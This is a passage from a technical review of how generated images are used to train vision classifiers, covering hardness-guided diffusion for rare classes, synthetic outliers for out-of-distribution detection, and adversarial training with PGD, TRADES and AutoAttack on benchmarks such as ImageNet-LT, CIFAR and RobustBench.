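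A text prompt alone can produce images of the wrong thing. For "carpenter's plane", the text-to-image model used by Askari-Hemmat and colleagues generated wooden aircraft, and for "sorrel" it generated the plant, although the class in the dataset is the horse. They therefore also give the generator a random real picture from the class, and they randomly set part of the picture's embedding to zero so that the results don't resemble it too closely.

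Entropy is also high for pictures that would confuse anybody, such as one of a pedestrian almost hidden behind a van. In *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided Diffusion*, Hayden and colleagues (2025) instead guide the generator with a differentiable estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data. In principle, this should avoid generating such pictures.

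### Results on rare classes

The main test used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with deliberately unequal class sizes. It has 115,800 photographs in 1,000 classes, which range from 5 to 1,280 photographs each. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues generated enough pictures to bring every class up to 1,300, about 1.3 million in all. The table gives accuracy in percent for classes with more than 100 real photographs ("common"), with 20 to 100 ("medium") and with fewer than 20 ("rare"). The first row shows results for a classifier trained only on real pictures, with a loss function that corrects for class size. Fill-Up is an earlier method that also adds synthetic pictures to small classes.

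| Training pictures | Synthetic | All | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 51.0 | 60.9 | 48.8 | 32.1 |
| Fill-Up | 2.6 million | 63.7 | 69.0 | 62.3 | 54.6 |
| Unguided, text prompt only | 1.3 million | 57.9 | 64.8 | 54.6 | 50.3 |
| Guided by loss | 1.3 million | 60.4 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 54.1 |
| Guided by hardness score | 1.3 million | 56.7 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| Guided by entropy | 1.3 million | 64.7 | 69.8 | 62.3 | 59.1 |

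Adding images generated with entropy guidance raised accuracy on rare classes by 27 points over training on real images alone, but images generated without guidance already raised it by 18 points. The text-to-image model was trained on an enormous collection of web images, so a class with five photographs in ImageNet-LT was probably not rare in that collection. Most of the gain comes from what the model learned there.

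The remaining 9 points don't all come from guidance either, because the guided pictures also used the real example picture and the unguided ones in the table didn't. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues separated these effects on the validation set. With the example picture but no guidance, accuracy was 60.2% overall and 54.8% on rare classes. Adding entropy guidance raised these to 65.7% and 57.7%. Guidance therefore added about 3 points on rare classes and 5.5 overall, so the other classes gained more than the rare ones. The benefit seems to come from hard pictures in general and not particularly from rare ones.

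The hardness score did the opposite, raising rare-class accuracy on the same validation set from 54.8% to 56.6% but lowering overall accuracy from 60.2% to 57.7%. This is the closest thing to a test of Sehwag and colleagues' idea on a classifier, and the result is not encouraging. But it isn't a fair test of their whole method, because it used a different generator and left out the discriminator that keeps pictures realistic. The score also needs a covariance for each class, and five photographs are too few to estimate a usable one in a feature space with hundreds of dimensions.

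Choosing among the three guided sets by FID, a measure of picture quality, would have meant picking the one that lowered overall accuracy. The pictures guided by the hardness score had the best FID, 10.8, and those guided by entropy had the worst, 21.4.

Entropy guidance was 1 point better overall than Fill-Up with half as many synthetic pictures, but the difference is small enough that details of training matter. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues report that making each training batch half real and half synthetic added nearly 4 points on its own, and that gain doesn't come from the choice of which pictures to generate.

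Gains were smaller when the classifier was already strong. Further training on entropy-guided images raised the rare-class accuracy of VL-LTR, a method for imbalanced data that starts from CLIP's weights, from 59.3% to 64.3%, but lowered its common-class accuracy from 84.5% to 83.6%. Overall accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 77.3%. The test set has the same number of images from every class. If common classes had dominated it as they do the training set, the same changes would probably have lowered overall accuracy.

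Results on Places-LT, a class-imbalanced dataset of place photographs, show a similar trade-off. With 1.8 million synthetic images each, entropy guidance was more accurate than Fill-Up on rare classes (40.0% against 35.1%) but less accurate on common ones (41.7% against 45.7%). Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 42.8% for entropy guidance and 42.6% for Fill-Up.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

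NICO++ comes closer than these imbalanced datasets to testing accuracy on rare examples within a class. It has images of 60 kinds of animals and objects in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. Some combinations have no training images, which makes them similar to the cow beside the clock. The usual metric is accuracy on the worst of the 360 combinations.

A classifier trained on the 62,657 real pictures got 35.0% accuracy on its worst combination of object and setting, and the best method without synthetic data got 43.3%. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues then added 229,000 synthetic pictures, bringing every combination to 811 pictures. When they generated the synthetic pictures without guidance, from prompts that named the object and the setting, accuracy on the worst combination was 32.7%. Guiding generation by entropy raised it to 49.2%, by loss to 45.6%, and by the hardness score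 to 40.8%. Average accuracy hardly changed, and was 85.3% both with entropy guidance and with real pictures alone.

This is probably the best evidence that guided pictures help with rare examples inside ordinary classes. Results from five training runs with different random seeds agree quite closely, with a spread of about 1 point for entropy guidance. However, the unguided pictures again lacked the real example picture, so guidance may account for only part of the 16.5-point difference. The test set also has only about 49 pictures per combination on average, so the result for the worst combination may be based on very few pictures.

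### Repeating the loop

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues collected feedback from the classifier only once, after it finished training. But a picture that is hard halfway through training may be easy by the end. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) repeat the feedback loop throughout training and use no real training pictures.

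The procedure, called deliberate practice, first trains the classifier on ordinary generated pictures and regularly checks its accuracy on real validation photographs. When accuracy has stopped improving for a set number of checks, the generator makes a new batch of pictures using entropy guidance from the current classifier. The batch is added to the training set and training resumes. This cycle repeats until a final phase, in which the learning rate falls and no new pictures are added.

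The guidance can be understood as a change in how often each picture turns up. If $p(x\mid y)$ is the generator's usual distribution for class $y$, the guided sampler aims approximately at a density proportional to

$$p(x\mid y)\;e^{\,\omega\,\mathrm{Ent}(x)} .$$

With $\omega=1$, a picture to which the classifier assigns ten equally likely classes has an entropy of 2.3, so its frequency rises tenfold relative to a picture classified with certainty. A picture that the generator would almost never make remains uncommon unless the classifier's prediction is very uncertain. The method therefore favors pictures that are both hard and reasonably plausible, which may be a better target than low density alone.

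In a controlled comparison with the same generator and number of training steps, deliberate practice needed far fewer pictures. On ImageNet, training on 640,000 generated pictures gave higher accuracy on real photographs than training on 13 million generated in advance. On a version with 100 classes, 400,000 did as well as 3 million. A guided picture took 1.82 times as long to generate as an ordinary one. Even if all 640,000 had been guided, they would have taken about as long to generate as 1.2 million ordinary pictures, which is over 90% less time than generating 13 million.

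### Shifted versions of ImageNet

Researchers usually test accuracy under distribution shift on four other sets of images of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs gathered by following ImageNet's original collection process. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains real photographs that people selected because a standard classifier misclassified them. Researchers call these natural shifts because nobody altered the images to produce them.

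The table compares a classifier trained on ImageNet's real photographs with two trained only on synthetic pictures. Fan and colleagues trained one of the latter two on 64 million ordinary synthetic pictures in an earlier study. Scores are accuracies in percent.

| Training pictures | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real | 82.6 | 70.9 | 32.5 | 44.6 | 29.4 |
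| 64 million ordinary synthetic | 54.0 | 46.0 | 32.4 | 52.5 | 9.4 |
| 9.1 million, deliberate practice | 55.1 | 49.3 | 36.0 | 57.2 | 13.4 |

Classifiers trained on deliberate practice's images beat those trained on real photographs on sketches and renditions, but hard examples can explain only part of the gain on renditions. Ordinary synthetic images already beat real ones there by 7.9 points, and deliberate practice added another 4.7. The most likely reason for the 7.9-point gain is that cartoons and paintings are hardly a shift for a classifier trained on synthetic images. The text-to-image model learned from a web full of them and sometimes generates them when asked for a photograph, while ImageNet's training set contains few.

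ImageNet-A is the better test here because it consists of hard, real photographs. The classifier trained with deliberate practice scored 13.4% on it, less than half the score of the one trained on real photographs. But it scored 4 points higher than the classifier trained on 64 million ordinary generated pictures, using a seventh as many. Guidance towards hard cases therefore seems to make synthetic data more useful for learning to classify hard photographs, though still much less useful than real data.

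Deliberate practice did not beat an earlier synthetic set on every test. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, it scored 74.3% on ordinary validation photographs, compared with 73.3% for a static set of 6.5 million generated pictures. On the matching part of ImageNet-V2, deliberate practice scored 66.3% and the static set scored 72.3%. Different research groups trained the two classifiers, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

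The main open question is whether hard synthetic pictures help when added to the full set of real photographs. The 2025 experiments use no real training pictures, and the 2023 experiments add synthetic pictures to real ones but don't use these shifted collections. Training one classifier on ImageNet plus a million entropy-guided pictures and another on ImageNet plus a million ordinary synthetic ones, then testing both on all four shifted collections, would answer the question.

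### When do hard examples help?

Ben Sorscher and colleagues found in 2022 that the best examples to keep when shrinking a dataset depend on its initial size. When data are plentiful, the hard examples are better to keep, because the easy ones mostly repeat what the classifier has already learned. The easy ones are more useful when data are scarce, because a classifier that has seen few examples hasn't yet learned roughly what a lobster looks like, and a few confusing images of lobsters won't teach it that.

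Askari-Hemmat and colleagues analyse a simple version of the same problem. The inputs $x$ are draws from a Gaussian, and the correct label is the sign of $w_0^{\top}x$, so the true boundary between the classes is a flat surface whose direction is given by $w_0$. A selecting classifier with direction $w_s$ keeps only the examples near its own boundary:

$$\lvert w_s^{\top}x\rvert \le \xi ,$$

where a smaller $\xi$ means a stricter choice. They derive the test error exactly in the limit of many dimensions and many examples, and find that a stricter choice gives higher accuracy for the same number of training examples, up to a point.

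The result depends on how closely $w_s$ points in the direction of $w_0$. If the selecting classifier is poor, the examples it selects as hard may be far from the true boundary. This is a reason to start with ordinary pictures and add hard ones later, as deliberate practice does, and to keep updating the selecting classifier. The theoretical model assumes that every label is correct, which leaves out an important difficulty, because generated pictures near a boundary are the most likely to be mislabeled.

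In practice, selecting too strictly can lower accuracy. In one experiment on the 100-class version, a classifier trained for 17,000 steps on 130,000 ordinary pictures, then received the 130,000 highest-entropy pictures from a pool. The pool size ranged from 130,000, where every picture was kept, to 2.4 million. As the pool grew, accuracy rose and then fell. It followed the same pattern as the guidance strength $\omega$ increased. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues suspect that the most uncertain pictures include harmful outliers, which fits with what happens when guidance pushes a picture too far.

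They also tracked what the generator produced for "school bus" during training. Early guided pictures had odd colours or no colour, and later ones showed unusual shapes and viewpoints. This is close to the desired progression, since a classifier probably learns more from a strange viewpoint than from a colour shift.

Their evidence that hardness changes over time is less convincing. Pictures that the classifier got wrong when they joined the training set had lower error earlier in training, before it had seen them. Some of this must be a selection effect, because pictures chosen for being wrong at one moment have 100% error at that moment, and their error at any other moment cannot be higher.

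A huge dataset can contain only five overturned buses, so data for that subpopulation are scarce. Sorscher's rule would then favour plain, easily recognisable pictures of overturned buses, whereas entropy guidance steers generation towards confusing ones. Neither group tested this extrapolation from a rule about whole datasets, but one could do so by generating each rare kind of picture at several levels of difficulty.

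### Would real pictures do better?

If much of the benefit comes from the web pictures that the generator learned from, one could skip the generator and search those pictures directly. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), Geng and colleagues compared fine-tuning CLIP on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion with fine-tuning it on real pictures retrieved from Stable Diffusion's training data. CLIP performed as well or better with the retrieved pictures on every task.

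Their synthetic pictures came from prompts, without feedback from a classifier, so guided ones might do better. The natural alternative to entropy guidance is to search the collection for real pictures on which the classifier has high entropy, but the tables in the two papers by Askari-Hemmat and colleagues don't include it. Until somebody runs that comparison, it remains possible that guidance uses a lot of compute to produce pictures that could be found in the collection.

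Retrieval is impossible when the generator's training data is private, as with medical scans, or when the combination is so unusual that no photograph shows it. In these cases, one can follow *DiffuLT* (2024), which trains a diffusion model on the imbalanced dataset itself and uses it to generate more examples of the rare classes. The generator then has no information from outside the dataset, as in Park and Um's test with faces, where the gains were small.

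### What the common examples lose

VL-LTR lost accuracy on common classes while gaining it on rare ones, and such an exchange can easily make the average worse. Let $r$ be the share of rare examples. If training on generated pictures lowers the error on rare examples by $a$ and raises the error on common ones by $b$, the average error falls only if

$$r\,a > (1-r)\,b .$$

Suppose that 1% of examples are rare, and that the classifier gets 30% of these wrong and 5% of the others. Its average error is $0.01\times 30+0.99\times 5=5.25\%$. If training on generated pictures halves the error on rare examples to 15% but raises the error on common ones to 5.2%, the average rises slightly, to $0.01\times 15+0.99\times 5.2=5.30\%$. With this improvement on rare examples, the average error increases whenever the error on common examples rises by more than about 0.15 points.

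When a distribution shift makes the rare examples common, the new classifier has a lower average error than the old one. If 10% of examples are of the rare kind, as with snow-covered signs in Norway, the new classifier's average error is 6.2%, compared with 7.5% for the old one. The new classifier does better whenever the rare share is above about 1.3%.

An average over the whole test set can also hide both changes. With 50,000 test pictures and an error near 5%, the measured average varies by about 0.1 points by chance, twice the difference in the example. The error on the 500 rare pictures among them varies by only about 2 points, so a drop from 30% to 15% would be clear. Park and Um's single score for all faces has this weakness, which separate scores for rare and common groups, like those for ImageNet-LT, avoid.

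## What if the generated examples are taught as belonging to no known class?

A classifier with ten classes gives every picture one of ten answers, even if the picture shows something else. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector trained on road scenes that makes a confident prediction for a moose, an animal absent from its training data. Generated pictures from sparse regions could help here too, if the classifier is trained to give them low confidence rather than a known label such as "bus". The hope is that it will then give low confidence to moose as well. Recognizing that an input belongs to none of the known classes is called out-of-distribution detection. This section calls such inputs "outsiders" and the generated training examples that stand in for them "outliers".

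The usual measure of detection is FPR95, the share of pictures from outside the known classes that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of pictures from the known classes. Lower is better, and random guessing would give 95%.

### A deliberately bad generator

The idea first served to improve accuracy. In *Good Semi-supervised Learning that Requires a Bad GAN*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) wanted to learn from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. Their classifier has $K$ real classes and an extra class for generated pictures, and it maximises

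$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\log P(y\mid x,\,y\le K)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\log P(y\le K\mid x)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\log P(K{+}1\mid x).$$

The loss terms reward the classifier for classifying labelled pictures correctly, putting unlabelled real pictures in any of the real classes, and putting generated pictures in an extra class.

Dai and colleagues prove that a perfect generator, which reproduces the data distribution exactly, gives this classifier no advantage over training on the labelled pictures alone. A "complement generator", whose pictures fill the gaps between and around the classes in feature space, does help. The extra class always scores 0, so every real class must score below 0 in a gap full of generated pictures. Suppose the classifier mistook a lobster for a crab. Its crab score would be above 0 at that lobster and at a correctly labelled crab. Because the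 score is linear in the features, it would also be above 0 everywhere on the straight line between them. That is impossible, because the line crosses the gap, where the score must be below 0.

The proof assumes that the classes form separate dense regions and that the generator fills the whole gap between them. *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) calls the second assumption too strong, because real images form a thin set and the generator would have to cover all the space around it.

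Dai and colleagues train a generator to produce varied pictures whose average features match those of real ones, and penalise any picture whose density is above a threshold. On house numbers with 1,000 labels, matching the features alone gave an error of 6.83%. Most of the improvement came from adding variety, along with a term that makes the classifier more decisive on unlabelled pictures, which lowered the error to 4.25%. The density penalty lowered it only to 4.19%, because the generated house numbers already had very low density and there was little to penalise. On handwritten digits, the penalty reduced the number of errors from 85 to 79.5, but the spread between runs was about 10.

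### Unsure at the boundary

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, turned the idea towards detection. They add a term to the usual loss that pushes the classifier's prediction on outliers towards the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every class the same probability:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\Vert\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

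KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the prediction is uniform and grows as the classifier becomes more confident.

The choice of outliers matters a great deal. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers, it learned to recognise house numbers but nothing more general. FPR95 fell from 86.3% to 0.2% for house numbers, but rose from 86.0% to 89.5% for photographs of scenes from another dataset, LSUN.

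They argue that outliers should lie close to the known data, since a classifier that is unsure just outside its classes will probably be unsure further away too. To make such outliers, they train a generative adversarial network with one term that rewards pictures on which the classifier is unsure and another that rewards pictures that look real. Together, these terms should lead the generator to the sparse boundary of the data. They train the generator and the classifier in turns, so that each improves the other. With this boundary GAN, FPR95 for the LSUN scenes fell from 86.0% to 60.9%, without any real outliers in training.

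*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports that even after much tuning, the boundary GAN covered only part of the boundary.

### Sampling from the edge of a Gaussian

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) creates outliers without a generator. It fits a Gaussian to each class in the classifier's feature space, as the hardness score does, but with one covariance shared by all classes. It then draws 10,000 points from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as an outlier.

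Suppose the feature space has two dimensions and the class is a standard Gaussian. The chance that a draw lands further than $r$ from the class average is $e^{-r^2/2}$. Setting this to 1 in 10,000 gives

$$r=\sqrt{2\ln 10{,}000}\approx 4.3,$$

whereas half of all draws land within 1.2. In 512 dimensions, a common size for such features, a typical draw lies 22.6 from the average and the one-in-10,000 draw about 25.3. The outlier is then only 12% further out than an ordinary example.

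VOS draws these outliers from the class's own Gaussian, so if that Gaussian described the class correctly, they would be rare members of the class. About 5 of every 50,000 real pictures would lie as far out. Labeling the outliers as belonging to no known class is justified only if real members become rare faster with distance than the Gaussian predicts, or if pictures from outside the known classes are more common than members at that distance.

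The training loss uses the energy $E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, where $f_k$ is the classifier's raw score for class $k$. Energy is low if at least one class scores high. A small network $\phi$ turns it into a probability that the input is familiar, $g(x)=1/(1+e^{\phi(E(x))})$, and the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[-\log g(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[-\log(1-g(v))],$$

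where $v$ is an outlier.

On CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of outsiders, VOS had an FPR95 of 24.9%, compared with 33.0% for the energy score without outliers. Accuracy barely changed, from 94.84% to 94.68%. On PASCAL VOC, which covers 20 kinds of everyday object, FPR95 for unfamiliar objects from COCO fell from 56.9% to 47.5%.

Part of this gain doesn't depend on finding the edge of a class. Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that the detector ranks a random known object as more familiar than a random unknown one. On PASCAL VOC, AUROC was 83.7% after training without outliers, 86.0% with plain Gaussian noise as outliers and 88.7% with VOS, so noise alone accounted for almost half of the improvement.

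When Du and colleagues put the outliers into an extra class instead, FPR95 was 65.3%, worse than with no outliers. An extra class makes more sense if one knows the outsiders in advance. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), on plant diseases, treats this approach as a rough upper bound on what is achievable with known, labelled outsiders, and calls having such outsiders a strong assumption.

### Turning the points into pictures

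VOS produces outliers as lists of numbers, whereas Dream-OOD, introduced in *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023), produces them as pictures. It first trains an image encoder whose embeddings line up with the text embeddings that Stable Diffusion uses for the class names. It then finds training pictures whose embeddings lie far from their neighbours, samples new points around those embeddings, and keeps the points that lie furthest out. Stable Diffusion receives each point in place of a class name's embedding and generates a picture. The sampling step comes from *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), or NPOS, which uses the points directly and doesn't assume that classes are Gaussian.

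The table gives FPR95, in percent, from Du and colleagues' comparison. Each figure is an average over four sets of outsiders for ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, or five sets for CIFAR-100. The first two methods use no outliers. ReAct limits unusually large feature values before computing a score.

| Method | Outliers | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | None | 48.68 | 80.19 |
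| ReAct | None | 41.17 | 77.46 |
| VOS | Feature points | 49.02 | 73.98 |
| NPOS | Feature points | 44.00 | 46.68 |
| Dream-OOD | Pictures | 38.76 | 40.31 |

On ImageNet-100, VOS does no better than the energy score alone, and Dream-OOD beats ReAct by only 2.4 points despite using 100,000 generated images. The gains on CIFAR-100 are much larger, but they depend on which unfamiliar images are used for testing, so neither Dream-OOD nor NPOS has learned to detect unfamiliar images in general. Dream-OOD accepts 58.75% of house-number images as belonging to a known class, compared with 11.14% for NPOS. On iSUN, another set of natural images, Dream-OOD accepts 1.10% and NPOS accepts 51.72%.

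### Newer results

In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the features closest to the border between two classes, push them across it and turn them into images. They report an average FPR95 of about 10.7% on CIFAR-100, which is 29.64 points lower than Dream-OOD's.

Such averages come mostly from easy outsiders, such as textures and house numbers. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) argue that near outsiders, such as a breed that an animal classifier has never seen, are a more important test. They report better results than earlier methods on such tests. The outliers they generate lie about as far out as the strangest 1% to 5% of real examples, but in directions in which the class hardly varies.

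The older methods look weaker on near outsiders. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested many detectors under the same rules, with separate pictures for tuning, because earlier papers had often tuned their methods on the test data. On CIFAR-10 with near outsiders, VOS had an AUROC of 87.70% and NPOS 89.78%. LogitNorm, which only rescales the classifier's scores during training and needs no outliers, reached 92.33%. No method was best on every dataset. A low FPR95 like BOOD's on CIFAR-100's usual outsiders is therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice an unfamiliar breed.

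### Member or outsider?

Hardness guidance and outlier synthesis target similar regions, but the first keeps the class label and the second labels the examples as outliers. *GOOD* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards low-density regions and treats the results as outliers. BOOD generates outliers at the border between classes, where entropy guidance also generates images that should keep their class label. Both approaches report gains, but hardness guidance is tested on accuracy within known classes, while outlier synthesis is tested on rejecting inputs from outside them.

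Whether a generated example belongs to a known class depends on the list of classes and what a person would call the picture, not on the density of the data around it. An overturned bus and a moose may be equally rare on the road, but only the bus belongs to a known class. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, accordingly defines outsiders for most tasks as examples whose labels don't overlap with the known ones, and Zhang and colleagues note that a blurry dog is still a dog. The right label can also depend on the application, since a toy bus is a bus for photo search but perhaps not for a car's vision system.

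Generated outliers often still belong to a known class. Du and colleagues found that blending the text embeddings of two classes easily produces such pictures. The CIFAR-10 pictures in *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (2026) have unusually low likelihoods but still look consistent with the dataset.

Du and colleagues also used their method to generate examples of known classes. They sampled points close to training pictures in dense regions, generated pictures from them and gave these the class label. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 87.28% to 88.46%, and on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A from 8.69% to 12.13%. Pictures generated from ordinary text prompts raised these only to 87.74% and 11.18%. This suggests giving class labels to pictures generated near the centre of a class and treating those far out as belonging to no known class, but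 it leaves out the disputed pictures in between. A direct test would train one classifier on pictures from sparse regions with class labels and another on the same pictures as outliers, then compare their accuracy on real rare pictures and their FPR95.

The nearest existing test is Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum detection, where the detector must reject outsiders but accept shifted pictures of known classes, such as the blurry dog. All current methods did much worse on this than on the standard test, so they seem to confuse unusual members with outsiders. Ordinary data augmentation, which keeps the class labels of altered pictures, improved detection on both tests, so teaching a classifier about unusual members need not make it worse at detecting outsiders.

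### What a wrong label costs

If a generated picture of an overturned bus serves as an outlier, the classifier learns to be unsure about real overturned buses. Suppose it can't distinguish the two, and a share $q$ of the training examples at that spot have the label "bus" while the rest are outliers. With Lee and colleagues' loss and $\beta=1$, counting every example equally, the best possible prediction gives "bus" the probability

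$$q+\frac{1-q}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $q=0.1$, "bus" gets a probability of 0.19 and every other class gets 0.09. "Bus" is still the top answer, but a detector would reject the picture. With an extra class for outliers, the classifier would answer "none" with probability 0.9, and "bus" would no longer be the top answer.

The usual scores can hide this damage. If 100 of 10,000 test pictures are rare members, a detector could reject all of them without affecting FPR95, because its threshold already allows it to reject 500 known pictures. Overall accuracy can also hide losses on rare pictures, so VOS's small drop on CIFAR-10 doesn't show whether accuracy fell on rare members. Research on datasets with rare classes gives this risk more attention. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes competitive accuracy on rare classes part of the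 goal, and *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) reports accuracy on common and rare classes separately.

The opposite mistake is to give a class label to an example that belongs to no known class. If a generator prompted for an unusual horse produces something closer to a moose, training on it as a horse teaches the classifier to label moose as horses with high confidence. Accuracy on the ordinary test set won't reveal this error, because that set contains no moose.

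When it is unclear what the pictures in a sparse region show, the better label depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $q$ now be the share of real inputs from that region that belong to the class, $a$ the cost of rejecting a member and $b$ the cost of accepting an outsider. The class label is better if

$$q\,a>(1-q)\,b .$$

If 80% of the generated examples belong to the class, labeling them as members is better unless accepting an outsider is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a member. That could easily be true in medicine, where a rejected scan goes to a doctor and an accepted one may lead to a wrong diagnosis, but it probably isn't true for a photo search engine.

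Some contamination is avoidable. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) paints unfamiliar objects into photographs, which can also alter known objects nearby. Unless one restores these, the outlier class will contain known objects. Just a quarter of the outliers gave most of the improvement in detection, with almost no loss on known objects, so anyone unsure about many of the generated pictures can probably discard them.

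## How robust does adversarial training with generated data make a classifier?

Diffusion models also supply ordinary pictures, with their usual class labels, for adversarial training. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, a CIFAR-10 classifier without any defence gets 94.78% of unaltered test pictures right. It gets none right if an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The top entry, trained with 300 million generated pictures, scores 93.68% on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attack.

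### How the attacker finds an alteration

The attacker in adversarial training usually runs projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the permitted limit and repeats one step:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{(k)}+a\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big).$$

The gradient shows whether raising a given pixel value would raise or lower the classifier's loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by the same amount $a$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value that has passed the limit back to the limit.

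Suppose a pixel value is 100, the limit is 8 and $a$ is 2. The value starts at random between 92 and 108, say at 95. If increasing the value raises the loss, the value moves to 97, then 99, and so on until the projection stops it at 108. It may turn back before then, because the other 3,071 values are also changing and the gradient changes with them. Training usually uses ten of these steps, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range.

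Such small changes do so much damage because there are so many of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, 8 steps come to 0.0314. If each of the gradient's 3,072 entries has size 0.01 and stays constant, moving every value in the harmful direction raises the loss by

$$3072\times 0.0314\times 0.01\approx 0.96,$$

which cuts the probability of the right class to 38% of what it was. If the values move up or down at random instead, most of the effects cancel and the loss typically changes by about 0.02. Random noise of the same size is therefore almost harmless.

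The attack takes a lot of compute because each of its steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a ten-step attack multiplies the compute for each training step by nine.

### Balancing clean and robust accuracy

Training only on altered pictures tends to lower clean accuracy. TRADES, a loss that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the developer set the balance:

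$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(x')\big).$$

The first term rewards the right answer on the unaltered picture. The second term penalises the largest change in the prediction that the attacker can cause, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The second term does not contain the label $y$, so a developer can also compute it for unlabelled pictures.

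Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tested five values of $\beta$ on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Clean accuracy fell steadily, from 95.21% at $\beta=2$ to 93.07% at $\beta=6$. Robust accuracy was highest at $\beta=3$, at 71.31%, and fell to 70.69% at $\beta=6$, so raising $\beta$ too far can reduce both.

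### Testing with AutoAttack

A classifier can seem robust only because its developers tested it with a weak attack. The standard test is now AutoAttack, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published it in 2020, and it combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss.
- APGD-DLR works the same way but targets the gap between the classifier's scores for the right class and for another class.
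- FAB searches for the smallest alteration that changes the answer.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that hurt the classifier.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Square Attack, one of the four, uses no gradients, so it can still work against defences that make the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the classifier's weakness. Several published defences on RobustBench have clean accuracy of about 90% and robust accuracy close to 0%.

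The full test takes a lot of compute, so some researchers shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses three of the attacks on a quarter of the test images, and its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

Even the full test only gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because somebody may find a better attack. MeanSparse, an entry on RobustBench, suppresses small variations in a trained classifier's internal features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the record, but an attack that gets around the suppression lowered this to 73.10%. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used alterations designed to fool the classifier it was based on. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists MeanSparse as the most robust classifier, with the uncorrected 75.28%.

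RobustBench doesn't accept defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying. Huang and colleagues explain that attacks designed for such a defence often break it, and that testing it properly takes more care and computation.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary training can usually continue for a long time without the classifier losing much test accuracy. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test pictures often rises and then falls, even though the training loss is still improving and clean accuracy is stable. Leslie Rice and colleagues studied this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. The classifier is still learning to resist alterations of its training pictures, but that resistance stops carrying over to new pictures.

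The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) hold back 1,024 training images, attack them after each epoch (50,000 training images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set), and keep the version of the classifier that is most accurate on the attacked images. Early stopping accounts for much of the field's initial progress. On RobustBench, robust accuracy is 44.04% for Madry and colleagues' original PGD training from 2018, 53.08% for TRADES, and 53.42% for Rice and colleagues' plain adversarial training with early stopping, though Rice and colleagues used a larger network.

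Adding more data is a more thorough remedy for robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues report that the overfitting disappeared when they added enough images from a good diffusion model.

### Why robustness needs more data

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues gave a theoretical reason in 2018, using a problem simple enough to work through by hand. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers from one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$:

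$$x=y\,\mu+\sigma z.$$

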